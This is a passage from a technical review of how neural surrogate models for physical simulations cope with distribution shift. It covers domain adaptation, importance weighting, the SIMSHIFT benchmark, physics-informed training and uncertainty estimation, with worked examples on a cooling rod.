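The success of foundation models on short forecasts in the tests by Park and colleagues does not necessarily contradict these results. Those tests compare the best of four pretrained models with different architectures, so they cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. They are more relevant to whether any foundation model is worth trying when data are scarce. The advantage on short forecasts is also little evidence of an advantage on long ones. In 140 of 144 trained configurations, the error was higher over the full forecast than over the short one, with a median ratio of about 2. The number of configurations with an error smaller than the field's own variation fell from 104 over the short forecast to 53 over the full one.

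### Learning an operator from examples in the prompt

In-context operator networks are meant to avoid fine-tuning altogether. Developers train the network on many operators so that it learns to infer an operator from example pairs. The user then supplies a few pairs from one operator, such as starting temperatures and later temperatures, and a new starting state. The network predicts the later state in a single pass without changing its weights.

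If the network infers the rule, more pairs should reduce its error. Mahowald (2026), in *Generalization Limits of In-Context Operator Networks for Higher-Order Partial Differential Equations*, trained such a network on 19 types of problem. Extra pairs lowered the average error across these familiar types, though not the error on every type. On the heat equation, which the network had not seen, the error stayed roughly constant however many pairs it received. Its predictions went in the right direction in five of six examples, but they smoothed sharp transitions too much, missed boundary values and underestimated the size of the variations. On a harder unseen class of equations, errors were about ten times those on familiar problems.

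Mahowald concludes that the network relies more on what it learned in pretraining than on the examples when it is given problems outside its training set. The project was small and used a modest network, so larger models may do better, but the test is worth repeating on them.

Mahowald also describes an earlier, more successful test. Researchers trained a network on conservation laws, equations in which a "flux" function f(u) determines how a quantity moves. The training fluxes were cubic polynomials, but the network also worked on the flux sin(u) − cos(u). For moderate values of u, however, that function is very close to the cubic −1 + u + u²/2 − u³/6, so the new equation may have been almost in-distribution.

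### Does broad training data remove the problem?

The same objection applies to foundation models in general: if the training data are broad enough, every case of interest becomes in-distribution and generalisation under shift no longer matters. This mostly benefits users. Someone who needs the rod's temperature at k = 7.5 wants training simulations up to k = 8, and does not care whether the model extrapolates. Training on several grids and adding simulated storms to weather records also bring cases of interest into the training distribution.

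A model trained on a wide range of each condition can still be less accurate on new combinations of them. Chu and colleagues varied the speed of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting state, training only on slow dynamics with simple states, medium with medium, and fast with complex. With equal amounts of each combination in training, the average error was 22.5% on those combinations and 28.2% on new pairings of the same values. It was 42.8% when the dynamics were slower or faster than any in training.

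They also tested whether a richer mixture helps by keeping the total amount of data fixed and shifting some of it from the simple cases to the complex ones. The error on unfamiliar speeds fell slightly, from 43.6% to 42.4%. The average degradation factor rose from 4.3 to 5.0, partly because the error on familiar cases fell too. This is weak evidence against the broad-data strategy, because all the mixtures contained the same three combinations in different proportions and none extended the range of speeds.

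Extending the training range changes what a test can show. If a model was trained on k up to 8, a small error at k = 7.5 is evidence that it works within its training range, and testing whether it extrapolates requires a larger value, such as k = 10. The corresponding test for a foundation model requires a public list of the pretraining data and a measure of how close the new equation is to anything on that list, because an equation with a new name may still be similar to one the model was trained on.

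## Training methods designed for distribution shift

Developers can't always run new simulations in the region that matters, so they may have to make better use of the data they have. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples,

min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Standard training minimises a model's average loss on the training data, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. The methods below change this objective, or adjust the trained model, to suit a different distribution, called the target. They differ mainly in what the developer must know about the target.

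### Importance weighting

Importance weighting multiplies each loss by the ratio of the target density to the training density:

min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

Importance weighting gives an input that is three times as common in the target distribution as in the training distribution three times the weight in the training loss. On average, the weighted loss then equals the expected error on the target distribution. This requires P(y|x) to be the same in both distributions, and every input that can occur in the target distribution must have nonzero probability in the training distribution.

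Suppose a developer fits a straight line to the rod's peak temperature at k = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At k = 5 the line gives 0.030, but the true value is 0.085. If users ask only about k = 4 and k = 5, equally often, those two examples each get a weight of 2.5 and the others get zero. The weighted line passes through both points. Its error at k = 1 is 0.31, but this doesn't affect these users.

Weighting helps here because a straight line can't fit all five points. A curve that passes through all of them has zero loss whatever the weights, so weighting gives no reason to change it. A large neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly may be in the same position.

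Uneven weights also waste data. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If one of 100 examples has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have a weight of 0.5 each, that one example has about half the total weight. The weights sum to 99.5 and their squares to about 2,525, so the effective sample size n_eff (99.5²/2,525) is about 4. The weighted average is therefore roughly as noisy as a plain average over four examples.

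If users ask only about k above 5, every training example has zero weight, so there is nothing left to train on. Software that estimates the ratio from samples may still return positive weights, which can hide the problem.

### Aligning features with unlabelled inputs

Domain adaptation uses inputs from the target without their solutions. Engineers often have such inputs because they know which shapes and materials they will want to simulate. One part of the network, φ, turns the input into a list of features, and another part, g, turns the features into a prediction. Training minimises

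(average loss of g(φ(x)) on the training data) + λ · d(φ(training inputs), φ(target inputs)),

where d measures how much the two sets of features differ. Deep CORAL compares their covariances. CMD (central moment discrepancy) compares their means and several higher moments. DANN trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, while φ learns to defeat it.

Matching features across the two distributions assumes that equal features imply equal outputs in both, which unlabelled inputs can't confirm. Suppose the training values of k are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and the target values from 5 to 9, and let the feature map φ leave k unchanged up to 5 and subtract 4 from anything larger. The two sets of features then match, and the training error can be zero as well. But k = 6 has the same feature as k = 2, so the model predicts 0.373 for it, about seven times the true value of 0.052.

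This makes λ hard to choose. A large λ rewards the network for discarding the difference between the old and new conditions, even if that difference determines the answer. With a very small λ, the method is effectively ordinary training.

### Invariant and worst-group learning

A developer who knows nothing about the target distribution can still use the variation within the training data if each example is labelled with its environment, such as a site, laboratory or instrument.

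Invariant learning looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. With R_e as the expected error in environment e, the objective is

min over g and φ of Σ_e R_e(g∘φ), subject to g being the best predictor from φ in every e.

A shortcut that works in some environments and fails in others can't meet this condition. The method assumes that the relation common to the training environments also holds in the target, and that the environments differ enough to expose the shortcuts. For example, splitting the climate record into decades may not be enough, because the carbon dioxide shortcut works in every decade.

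Worst-group training minimises the largest group error instead of the average:

min over f of max over j of R_j(f).

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has an error of 0.3 in every group. The other has no error in half the groups and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25, while worst-group training selects the first because its highest group error is lower, at 0.3.

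Worst-group methods assume that the target is a mixture of the training groups. The error on the target is then a weighted average of the group errors, so it can't exceed the worst of them. This limit doesn't apply to a new kind of group, which may be why a worst-group method did so badly at the hottest sites in the flux-tower study.

### Adapting a finished model

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model on a small batch of unlabelled target inputs just before it makes its predictions. It suits users who have the model but not its training data. Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics*, minimise

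(mismatch between new and stored feature statistics) + λ · (error on a few stored training examples).

The second term keeps the model close to what it learned. The method stores only eight examples, chosen to span as much of the feature space as possible, and updates φ but not g. It assumes that P(y|x) has not changed and that the features follow a normal distribution.

Fine-tuning, which users of foundation models also rely on, requires m solved target cases (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) and minimises

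(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(y′ᵢ, f(x′ᵢ)),

usually with small or few steps, so that the model keeps most of what it knew. The assumption is that the solved cases represent the rest of the target. Even one can help a great deal. The rod's quadratic curve, fitted at k = 1, 3 and 5, is wrong by 0.095 at k = 6.5. If the developer adds the true value at k = 7.5 and fits a cubic, the error at 6.5 falls to 0.008. At k = 10, however, the cubic gives −0.167, which is impossible for a rod that starts warm and has its ends held at zero.

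### What image benchmarks show

Most tests of these methods use image classification. Typically, a model is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then has to identify objects in sketches. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a test suite that tuned specialised methods and ordinary training with equal care. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), no method in the suite beat ordinary training by more than 1%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits this result with renewing the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

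More recent tables show similar results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies on that test of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches: 85.5% for ordinary training, 86.2% for CORAL, 84.4% for a worst-group method, 83.7% for DANN and 83.5% for invariant learning. These figures come from earlier papers, so they aren't new evidence. *DGSAM* (2025) reports results on wildlife photographs from four camera locations, where CORAL and invariant learning were about 1.5 points more accurate than ordinary training. But ordinary training's accuracy had an uncertainty of 4.4 points at one location and ranged from 36% to 57% across locations.

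In *PAPT++* (2026), ordinary training and eight older specialised methods all scored between 68.6% and 69.2% on images at five levels of shift. However, the models were trained on a single domain, so methods that rely on comparing several domains had little to compare.

There is some evidence of progress. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.4% over ordinary training on five benchmarks. However, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a version of ordinary training with further tuning, beat all the recent methods on DomainBed. A gain of a few points therefore means little unless the researchers tuned the ordinary training just as thoroughly.

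### SIMSHIFT: domain adaptation for engineering simulations

Image benchmarks are a poor guide to physical surrogate models, which predict whole fields of numbers and often face conditions outside their training range. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a benchmark based on four industrial problems: rolling a hot metal slab, bending a metal sheet, spinning the rotor of an electric motor at burst speed, and cooling electronics with a finned heatsink. The datasets range from 512 to 5,000 simulations. All the problems are steady-state, so the benchmark doesn't test how errors build up over time.

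For each problem, the researchers split the range of one important parameter into a training region and a target region that do not overlap. In the medium version of the rolling task, the training cases reduce the slab's thickness by 1% to 12.5%, and the target cases by more, up to 15%. There are also easy and hard versions.

The same change in a parameter can matter more in one problem than in another, so a classifier was also trained to tell training solutions from target solutions. Its accuracy was converted into a distance from about 0 (indistinguishable) to 2 (perfectly separable). At medium difficulty, the distance was 0.31 for the motor, 0.93 for forming, and about 1.77 for both rolling and the heatsink.

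The study tested Deep CORAL, CMD, DANN and DARE-GRAM, the last of which aligns the inverses of matrices built from products of the features. Seven values of λ, four random seeds and three or four architectures per task gave 1,508 trained models.

For each task, the next table gives the error in the field that the researchers identify as most important. It compares the combination of architecture, adaptation method and selection rule that had the lowest average target error with the same architecture without adaptation. Choosing the combination after seeing the results biases the comparison in favour of adaptation.

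| Task | Parameter shifted | Field | Training range, no adaptation | Target, no adaptation | Target, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | Reduction in thickness | Plastic strain (10⁻²) | 0.044 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Sheet forming | Sheet thickness | Plastic strain (10⁻²) | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Electric motor | A rotor slot diameter | Stress (MPa) | 2.43 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| Heatsink | Number of fins | Temperature (K) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 14.2 |

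Adaptation lowered the error by 3% to 5% on three tasks and raised it by nearly 10% on the fourth. On the forming and motor tasks, the shift had barely raised the error before adaptation. On the rolling task, the shift multiplied the error by 20, and adaptation removed almost none of that increase. Adaptation helped more with some other physical fields, lowering the error in von Mises stress, a combined measure of stress, by 14% in rolling and the error in dynamic pressure by 28% for the heatsink.

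Setinek and colleagues rank the models by their average error over all fields, each rescaled to a common unit, but the errors in the separate fields are safer evidence. With adaptation, the average fell by 24% to 26% in the four cases above. It also fell by 20% to 26% on test cases from the training range, where no single field improved by more than 6%. An average can't fall by more than every one of its parts, so the averages with and without adaptation were probably not calculated in the same way.

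The choice of architecture affected error more than adaptation did. In the rolling task, a graph network (GraphSAGE) and a transformer (Transolver) had similar strain errors in the training range, 0.044 and 0.049. Their errors rose to 0.88 and 3.89 on the target data, and the best adaptation method that did not use target solutions reduced the transformer's error only to 3.34.

Target solutions may also be practical to compute for some problems. One rolling simulation took about 25 seconds on one laptop core, so that core could run about 3,500 simulations in the roughly 24 hours it takes to train the graph network with seven values of λ on a data-centre GPU. Adapting without target solutions makes more sense for the heatsink, where a single simulation took 11 to 18 hours.

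### Choosing a model without target solutions

A developer who trains with seven values of λ has to pick one of the resulting models. The developer can't use the usual method, choosing the model with the lowest error on the target, because it requires the target solutions, which the developer doesn't have. Setinek and colleagues compared three substitutes. Source-best takes the model with the lowest error on held-out training cases. Importance-weighted validation multiplies those errors by the density ratio, and deep embedded validation (DEV) is a variant of it. For reference, the researchers also chose models using the true target solutions.

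These are the strain errors (in units of 10⁻²) for the graph network on the rolling task, adapted with CMD:

| How the model was chosen | Error in the training range | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.044 | 0.88 |
| Source-best | 0.042 | 4.45 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.042 | 1.03 |
| DEV | 0.045 | 7.65 |
| True target solutions | 0.041 | 0.89 |

All the models looked equally good in the training range, yet the one DEV chose was nearly nine times worse on the target domain than a model with no adaptation. Even with the true solutions, CMD did not improve on ordinary training here.

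Other methods besides CMD were also affected. On the rolling task, adaptation increased the strain error in 25 of the 36 combinations of architecture, adaptation method and selection rule that use no target solutions. It reduced the error in 6 of the 12 combinations with importance-weighted validation, 3 of the 12 with source-best and 2 of the 12 with DEV. Deep CORAL was the most dependable method for the graph network and the transformer, but it made a third architecture, PointNet, worse under every selection rule.

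Importance-weighted validation isn't well justified in these tests either. The training and target regions don't overlap, so the true weight of every held-out training case is zero. Any positive weights come from approximations in estimating the ratio of target to training density. A few solved target cases would be a much better check, because errors five or nine times too large are easy to spot.

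Zimmel and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied test-time adaptation to the four SIMSHIFT tasks. Their method uses importance weighting to choose the size of the updates and the stopping point. It reduced the average error by 2.9% in rolling, 2.5% in forming and 1.2% for the heatsink, and left the motor error unchanged. Using the true solutions to choose the settings would have reduced the rolling error by only 6%.

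The gains on these four tasks were small, but the method did no harm. Tent, an established method designed for classifiers, raised the error on all four, and by more than tenfold on the motor task. SSA, another existing method, designed for models with a single numerical output, raised it on three. The largest gain that Zimmel and colleagues report, about 7%, seems to come from a separate test on designing heat conductors. Results in that test varied so much that the gain could easily be due to chance.

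### Which methods to try

Carefully tuned ordinary training is always the baseline, and developers should keep the unadapted model in case the adapted one performs worse. If they can run more simulations, the target inputs are probably more useful for choosing new training data than for aligning features. Known symmetries or conservation laws can help even when nothing is known about the target. If the relation between inputs and outputs differs between sites or instruments, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* recommends adapting each prediction to the site or instrument the case comes from.

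| Known about the target | Worth trying | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training on all the data; worst-group training if the mixture of known groups may change; invariant learning if the environments differ in many ways | Error on whole groups held out of training |
| Inputs only, inside the training range | Importance weighting | Effective sample size, and whether the model is too simple to fit all the data |
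| Inputs only, outside the training range | Deep CORAL with several values of λ; test-time adaptation if the training data are unavailable | A few target solutions, if at all possible, before using the adapted model |
| A few solutions | Choosing among models already trained, then fine-tuning | Error on solved target cases that played no part in either step |

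## Building physical knowledge into the model

The training methods above depend on what the developer knows about the target cases. Knowledge of the physics can help even when those cases are unknown, because a physical law that holds in the training data also holds beyond it. Developers can build this knowledge into the inputs, the architecture, the training loss or the program around the network. Some of these approaches guarantee a property for every input, while others only encourage it on the training cases.

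### Rescaling the inputs

In the rod's solution, exp(−kπ²t) sin(πx), k and t appear only as the product kt, so a rod that conducts heat twice as fast reaches the same state in half the time. Suppose the training simulations cover k from 1 to 5 and t up to 0.1. The query k = 7.5, t = 0.05 lies outside the range of k, but its kt is 0.375, and the training data cover kt up to 0.5. A straight line between the simulated peaks at kt = 0.35 and kt = 0.40 gives 0.0255. This is within 3% of the true value, 0.0247, whereas the quadratic in k was wrong by a factor of ten.

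The Buckingham Pi theorem generalises this. It implies that a problem needs as many dimensionless inputs as it has original inputs, minus the number of independent units. For a rod of any length L, the five inputs (k, t, x, L and the starting peak temperature) involve metres, seconds and degrees, so two dimensionless inputs are enough, x/L and kt/L². *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) automates the procedure with software that finds products of powers of the inputs whose units cancel, trains an ordinary model on these products, and multiplies the output by a factor that restores its units. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which models trained on dimensionless variables could predict outside the training support.

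More than one set of products is possible. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025), which studies air or water flowing past a surface, selects the three products for which the unavoidable prediction error is smallest.

Rescaling helps only if the dimensionless inputs fall inside the range covered by the training data. At t = 0.1, the same rod has kt = 0.75, which is outside that range. In fluids, the key quantity is often the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by viscosity. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) gives this number to a neural operator as an input. But a flow with a Reynolds number a hundred times higher than any in training may be turbulent, and rescaling will not make it resemble the training data.

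Rescaling also fails when new physics enters. Suppose the rod loses heat through its sides at a rate h, so that

∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x² − hu.

The peak is then exp(−kπ²t − ht), which depends on ht as well as kt. With h = 2, a rod with k = 3.75 at t = 0.1 has a peak about 10% lower than one with k = 7.5 at t = 0.05, although kt is the same. A model that receives only kt must predict the same peak for both. Villar and colleagues therefore assume that the list of relevant quantities is complete, and discuss unknown constants as a limitation.

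### Symmetries and exact constraints

A symmetric, or equivariant, architecture satisfies

f(g·a) = g·f(a)

for every input a and every transformation g in some set. For the rod, g could be a reflection that swaps the two ends. A simple way to build this in is to average the model's prediction with the reflected prediction for the reflected input. If every training rod had its hot spot on the left, the model would then be equally accurate for hot spots on the right.

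Building a symmetry into a model extends the region the data cover to reflected, rotated or shifted copies of the training cases, but it provides no information about other cases. The rod model that multiplies mode 10 by 0.5 already obeys the reflection symmetry, as does a model with any other set of multipliers, so imposing the symmetry would not correct the error. Imposing a false symmetry also causes errors. If the rod is copper at one end and steel at the other, and the material isn't among the inputs, no amount of data will make a reflection-symmetric model accurate.

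Developers can also train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data, but the symmetry then holds only approximately. In *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tried this for two-dimensional fluid flow, using small shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and it improved the model only marginally.

A model with an exact constraint cannot violate it. If the prediction has the form x(1 − x)N(x, t), where N is the network's output, it is zero at both ends of the rod, x = 0 and x = 1, whatever N is. For a conserved quantity such as mass, the program can correct each prediction so that the total is right. The correction can be the same everywhere or, as in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, larger where the model is less certain.

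Constraints usually narrow the range of possible answers but leave more than one. The rod's peak can't be negative and can't rise with k, so a model with both constraints and the right value at k = 5 must predict between 0 and 0.085 at k = 7.5. This excludes the quadratic's 0.244 and the straight line's −0.094, but it still allows 0.085, which is more than three times the true value.

### Penalties based on the equation

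A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a network û(x, t) that developers train to satisfy the equation. Its residual for the rod is

r = ∂û/∂t − k ∂²û/∂x²,

which is zero for an exact solution. The usual loss, as Dai and colleagues set it out, is a weighted sum:

λ_F · mean(r²) + λ_B · (boundary error) + λ_IC · (initial error) + λ_data · (error on measurements).

Each error is typically an average of squares. The program evaluates r at a finite set of collocation points, and training can proceed without measurements or solved cases.

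If the equation is right and the measurements have no noise, the true solution makes every term zero, so a perfectly trained network would be the same for any positive weights. In practice, training stops before every term reaches zero, and the weights affect which errors remain. The terms can have very different scales. Taking the second derivative multiplies the size of mode j by π²j², so an error that is constant in time adds 10,000 times as much to the squared residual in mode 10 as an equal error in mode 1. A prediction of zero everywhere satisfies the equation and the boundary conditions exactly, and only the initial term rules it out. If that term has a very small weight, training may stay near this useless answer for a long time.

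There is no standard way to set the weights in a physics-informed loss. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies on detecting faults in equipment and predicting how long it will last. Most of those that use such a loss fix the weights or tune them by trial and error.

Dai and colleagues list other common training failures. The gradients of different loss terms may conflict, evenly spread collocation points may miss sharp features, and a low average loss can hide large violations in a few places. PINNs can perform poorly even without any distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) quotes benchmark errors of 0.19 for a PINN and 0.0081 for an FNO on a diffusion–reaction equation, which describes two chemicals that spread and react. The PINN's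 relative error was 160%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

A physics-informed neural operator adds the same kind of penalty to the ordinary loss over a family of cases:

(average error on solved inputs) + λ · (average squared residual on chosen inputs).

The chosen inputs need no solutions, so they can include many more cases than the developer could afford to simulate.

However, a penalty enforced only at training inputs guarantees nothing elsewhere. In the rod model with one multiplier per mode, inputs made from modes 1 to 3 give a residual that doesn't contain the multiplier for mode 10, so the penalty can be zero while that multiplier is still 0.5. Adding one input that contains mode 10 would fix this, even without a computed solution, because the residual would then depend on that multiplier. An equation-based penalty is therefore best seen as a way to broaden the training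 data without running the solver. The developer still has to choose which inputs to include, and training still has to succeed. In the earlier tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues, such a penalty made neural operators less accurate.

### NOVA: refitting the last layer to each new case

Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the equation to the new case itself. Their method, NOVA, works as follows:

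1. Train a convolutional network briefly on solved cases, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. For a new case, write the prediction as a weighted sum of the features from the frozen layers, with unknown weights θ.
3. Substitute this sum into the equation and the boundary and initial conditions at many points. For a linear equation, this gives a linear system Aθ = b.
4. Find the θ that minimises ‖Aθ − b‖² + λ‖θ‖², which takes one step of linear algebra. For a nonlinear equation, repeat the step with coefficients taken from the previous answer.
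5. If the system changes over time, repeat steps 2 to 4 for each time step.

The developers also search through 200 architectures and keep the one with the lowest validation error after this refitting.

The table gives root-mean-square errors. The baseline is an FNO for the first problem and, for the other two, a U-Net chosen by a similar search.

| Problem | Change from training | Baseline, in-distribution | Baseline, shifted | NOVA, in-distribution | NOVA, shifted |
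|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion–reaction | Geometric starting patterns instead of random noise | 0.0081 | 0.79 | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| Navier–Stokes | Four inlets instead of one to three | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.044 | 0.095 |
| Nonlinear heat | Three new source terms | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.97 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 to 0.030 |

Wei and colleagues describe NOVA's errors under shift as one to two orders of magnitude below those of data-driven baselines, which is true of the first and third problems but not of the Navier–Stokes equations. On those, NOVA's error was lower than the baseline's by a factor of 4.8 without the shift and 5.4 with it. Both models' errors a little more than doubled with the fourth inlet, so NOVA was more accurate but hardly more robust.

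Most of the gain comes from refitting the model with the equation, and much less comes from the architecture search. On the diffusion–reaction problem, NOVA's error under shift was 0.0046. When the researchers trained the same architecture for 500 epochs on data alone, the error was 0.31, or 67 times as large. When they instead refitted an architecture with only median training loss, the error was 0.0060.

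NOVA solves a system of equations at every time step, which makes it partly a solver. Under the rules for a fair comparison, it should therefore be tested against a conventional solver at matched accuracy, as well as against other networks. Its frozen features also limit the solutions it can produce. If they can't represent a ten-cycle wave, no choice of θ will produce one.

The tests cover new starting states, inlet layouts and source terms. NOVA also outperformed the U-Net in a further test on flow mixing, where one coefficient fell below its training range. The tests don't cover new grids, three-dimensional problems or Reynolds numbers other than 500. In every test, NOVA was given the equation that defined the correct answers, so none of them measured how well it performs when the equation is slightly wrong.

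Wei and colleagues also used NOVA to guide a program that designs small fluid channels. Over ten designs, this guidance lowered the pressure drop by about 15% on average, as measured afterwards with a conventional solver. Guidance from the U-Net brought no significant improvement. This is useful evidence because a design program tends to select designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, but the test was small, with only ten designs and one objective.

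### Training on simplified physics

Ma and colleagues put physical knowledge into the training data. They use half of their simulation compute on a simplified equation that keeps the main process and drops the terms that are slow to compute. For diffusion–reaction, they keep diffusion and drop the reactions; for the Navier–Stokes equations, they keep the transport of fluid by its own motion and drop pressure and viscosity. In two dimensions, one full flow simulation takes about as much compute as 24 simplified ones. They train one network on both equations together, with a separate last layer for each.

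Ma and colleagues also tested coarse simulations, which are another way to generate data with little compute. The table gives the relative errors of an FNO, averaged over three seeds, for similar amounts of simulation compute. The first row for each equation is the training condition.

| Equation and condition | Full simulations only | With coarse simulations | With simplified physics |
|---|---|---|---|
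| Diffusion–reaction, ratio of diffusion rates 5 | 2.87% | 2.35% | 2.32% |
| Ratio 1 | 4.11% | 3.05% | 3.29% |
| Ratio 100 | 7.54% | 6.64% | 5.32% |
| Navier–Stokes, viscosity 0.01 | 5.22% | 4.62% | 1.74% |
| Viscosity 0.05 | 8.55% | 7.29% | 2.22% |
| Viscosity 0.0001 | 3.67% | 2.72% | 1.31% |

The gain on the flow problem is large and well outside the spread between seeds. On diffusion–reaction, coarse simulations did about as well with the FNO, and slightly better under all three conditions with a transformer. Some of the benefit there probably comes from having more data of any relevant kind.

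The method hardly helped on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where the error in the strongly chaotic regime fell from 2.00% to 1.97%. The simplified equation omits the nonlinear term, which is essential to the chaos, so the extra simulations contained little information about the harder cases.

This study mainly tests changes in coefficients and starting conditions, as well as reconstructions of real smoke plumes. It doesn't test new types of boundary or new grids. Its forecasts are also short, since the models receive ten earlier frames and the longest reported runs are five steps. The low-viscosity results in the table are weak evidence about turbulence, because each FNO had a lower error at low viscosity than in the training condition. In three-dimensional flow, however, low viscosity was harder than the training condition, and simplified physics still reduced the FNO's low-viscosity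 error from 8.4% to 6.0%.

*Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* also builds on simpler processes, but combines them after training. The method searches for a sequence of operators, trained on different dynamics, that together approximate an unseen system. For the rod with heat loss through its sides, applying an operator for conduction and then one for heat loss gives the exact answer, because the two effects multiply. In most systems the processes interact, so alternating between them is accurate only over short steps.

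### Learned parts inside a conventional model

Another approach keeps the conventional solver and uses a network only for what the solver lacks, so only the network has to generalise. For the rod, the program could compute conduction from the known equation and learn the heat loss −hu from data. If h doesn't depend on k, data with k between 1 and 5 are enough to find h, and the combined model is also right at k = 7.5.

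In fluid simulation, the missing part is often the effect of eddies too small for the grid, which modellers represent with a closure term. *SINO* (2026) learns such terms with a neural operator that measures each frequency relative to the highest one the grid can represent. It therefore treats a 16-cycle wave on a 64-point grid like a 32-cycle wave on a 128-point grid. This suits flows whose eddies behave alike at different sizes, and should work less well at sizes where viscosity damps the eddies.

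Braun and colleagues describe similar combinations of physical and learned models for equipment. In one study, a physical model predicts a battery's voltage and temperature, and a statistical model learns the physical model's errors on healthy cells. The combination could detect smaller faults than the physical model alone. In another, a learned model estimates the damaged area of a gear from its vibrations, and a physical law of damage growth converts that area into an estimate of the gear's remaining life. In many other studies, the physical model only supplies inputs to a network, whose predictions can still be physically impossible.

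A learned part can also compensate for an error elsewhere in the program. Suppose the solver uses a conductivity 10% too low, the rod has no heat loss, and all the training data have k = 3. The learned term can match the peaks perfectly by adding a false heat loss. At k = 7.5 and t = 0.05, the combined model then gives 0.031, which is 25% too high. The error would be 45% without the learned term, but the remaining 25% can't be detected from the training data, which the model fits perfectly.

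### What most generalisation claims test

NOVA and the simplified-physics method were at least tested on conditions their training data didn't contain, which is unusual in the literature on equipment health. Braun and colleagues found that studies reported better predictive performance for every kind of physics-informed method, but most of the evidence on generalisation came from held-out cases within the range of the training conditions. The studies almost never tested the methods directly on new conditions or equipment.

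If a study adds simulated data that cover a wider range of loads than the measurements, the physics-informed model has a wider training range than the baseline, and its advantage may come entirely from that. Researchers would have to give the baseline the same coverage to tell whether the physics itself helps. Many studies also fail to test their model with only the physics removed, so a larger network or more careful tuning could account for the gain.

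Building in physical knowledge can also leak information about the test set into the model. Braun and colleagues describe a study that fitted the constants in two laws of metal fatigue to the whole dataset before splitting it, so the physics-informed model had information from the test cases that the baseline lacked. Researchers should fit physical constants on the training data alone, as they would a network's weights.

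The review covers machines of several kinds, and about half its studies are on batteries or bearings. Its findings therefore can't be transferred directly to neural operators, but the same questions apply to both fields.

### Wrong and incomplete physics

Suppose a developer penalises violations of the plain heat equation, but the real rod also loses heat through its sides with h = 2. Plentiful measurements can bring the prediction closer to the truth, but the equation determines the answer where there are none. The predicted peak there is 10% too high at t = 0.05 and 2.7 times the true value at t = 0.5. Checking the prediction against the same equation would not reveal the error.

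Incomplete physics does the most harm under distribution shift, where developers rely on it most, because an effect that was negligible in training may dominate in the new conditions. Braun and colleagues warn that enforcing only some of the physics can make a prediction look more trustworthy than it is. It can also make error bars too narrow, although few studies have measured this.

Ma and colleagues measured how much choosing the wrong simplification increases error. When they kept the reactions and dropped diffusion, the error rose by up to 64% compared with using full simulations alone. In the flow problem, keeping viscosity instead of transport raised it by up to 13%. They propose checking a simplification before training by running the full and simplified equations from the same starting state and comparing the results. For the diffusion–reaction problem, the distance from the full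 solution was 0.55 with diffusion alone and 5.8 with reactions alone.

That check requires a trusted full equation. If the developer suspects the equation is incomplete, a learned correction inside the solver is safer than an exact constraint, because data can then change the result. The developer should also train the same network without the physics and compare the two models on real measurements from the most unusual conditions available. If the physics-informed model is more accurate on ordinary cases but less accurate on these, the equation probably lacks something that matters under unusual conditions.

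## Estimating uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar inputs

Gaps in the data or the physics can make a prediction badly wrong without making it look unusual. Users therefore want an error bar with each prediction, or at least a warning when an input is unlike the training data.

### Noise and ignorance

An error bar can reflect noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or ignorance about the right model (epistemic uncertainty). If a thermometer on the cooling rod is accurate to 0.01, a single reading will be off by about that much, however good the model is. The four rules' predictions for the peak at k = 7.5 range from −0.094 to 0.244 because the right model is unknown, and one simulation at k = 7.5 would resolve the disagreement.

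Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on what the model receives. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, give the example of a random coefficient, which makes the output noisy only if the model doesn't receive it as an input. Surrogates trained on simulations face little noise because a solver is effectively deterministic. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) therefore treats ignorance about the operator as the dominant kind of uncertainty.

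Bayesian methods express this ignorance as a probability distribution over the network's weights θ. They start from a prior distribution, update it on the training data D, and average the predictions for an input a:

p(u | a, D) = ∫ p(u | a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods average over a few sampled sets of weights. An ensemble gets these sets by training several networks from different random starting values.

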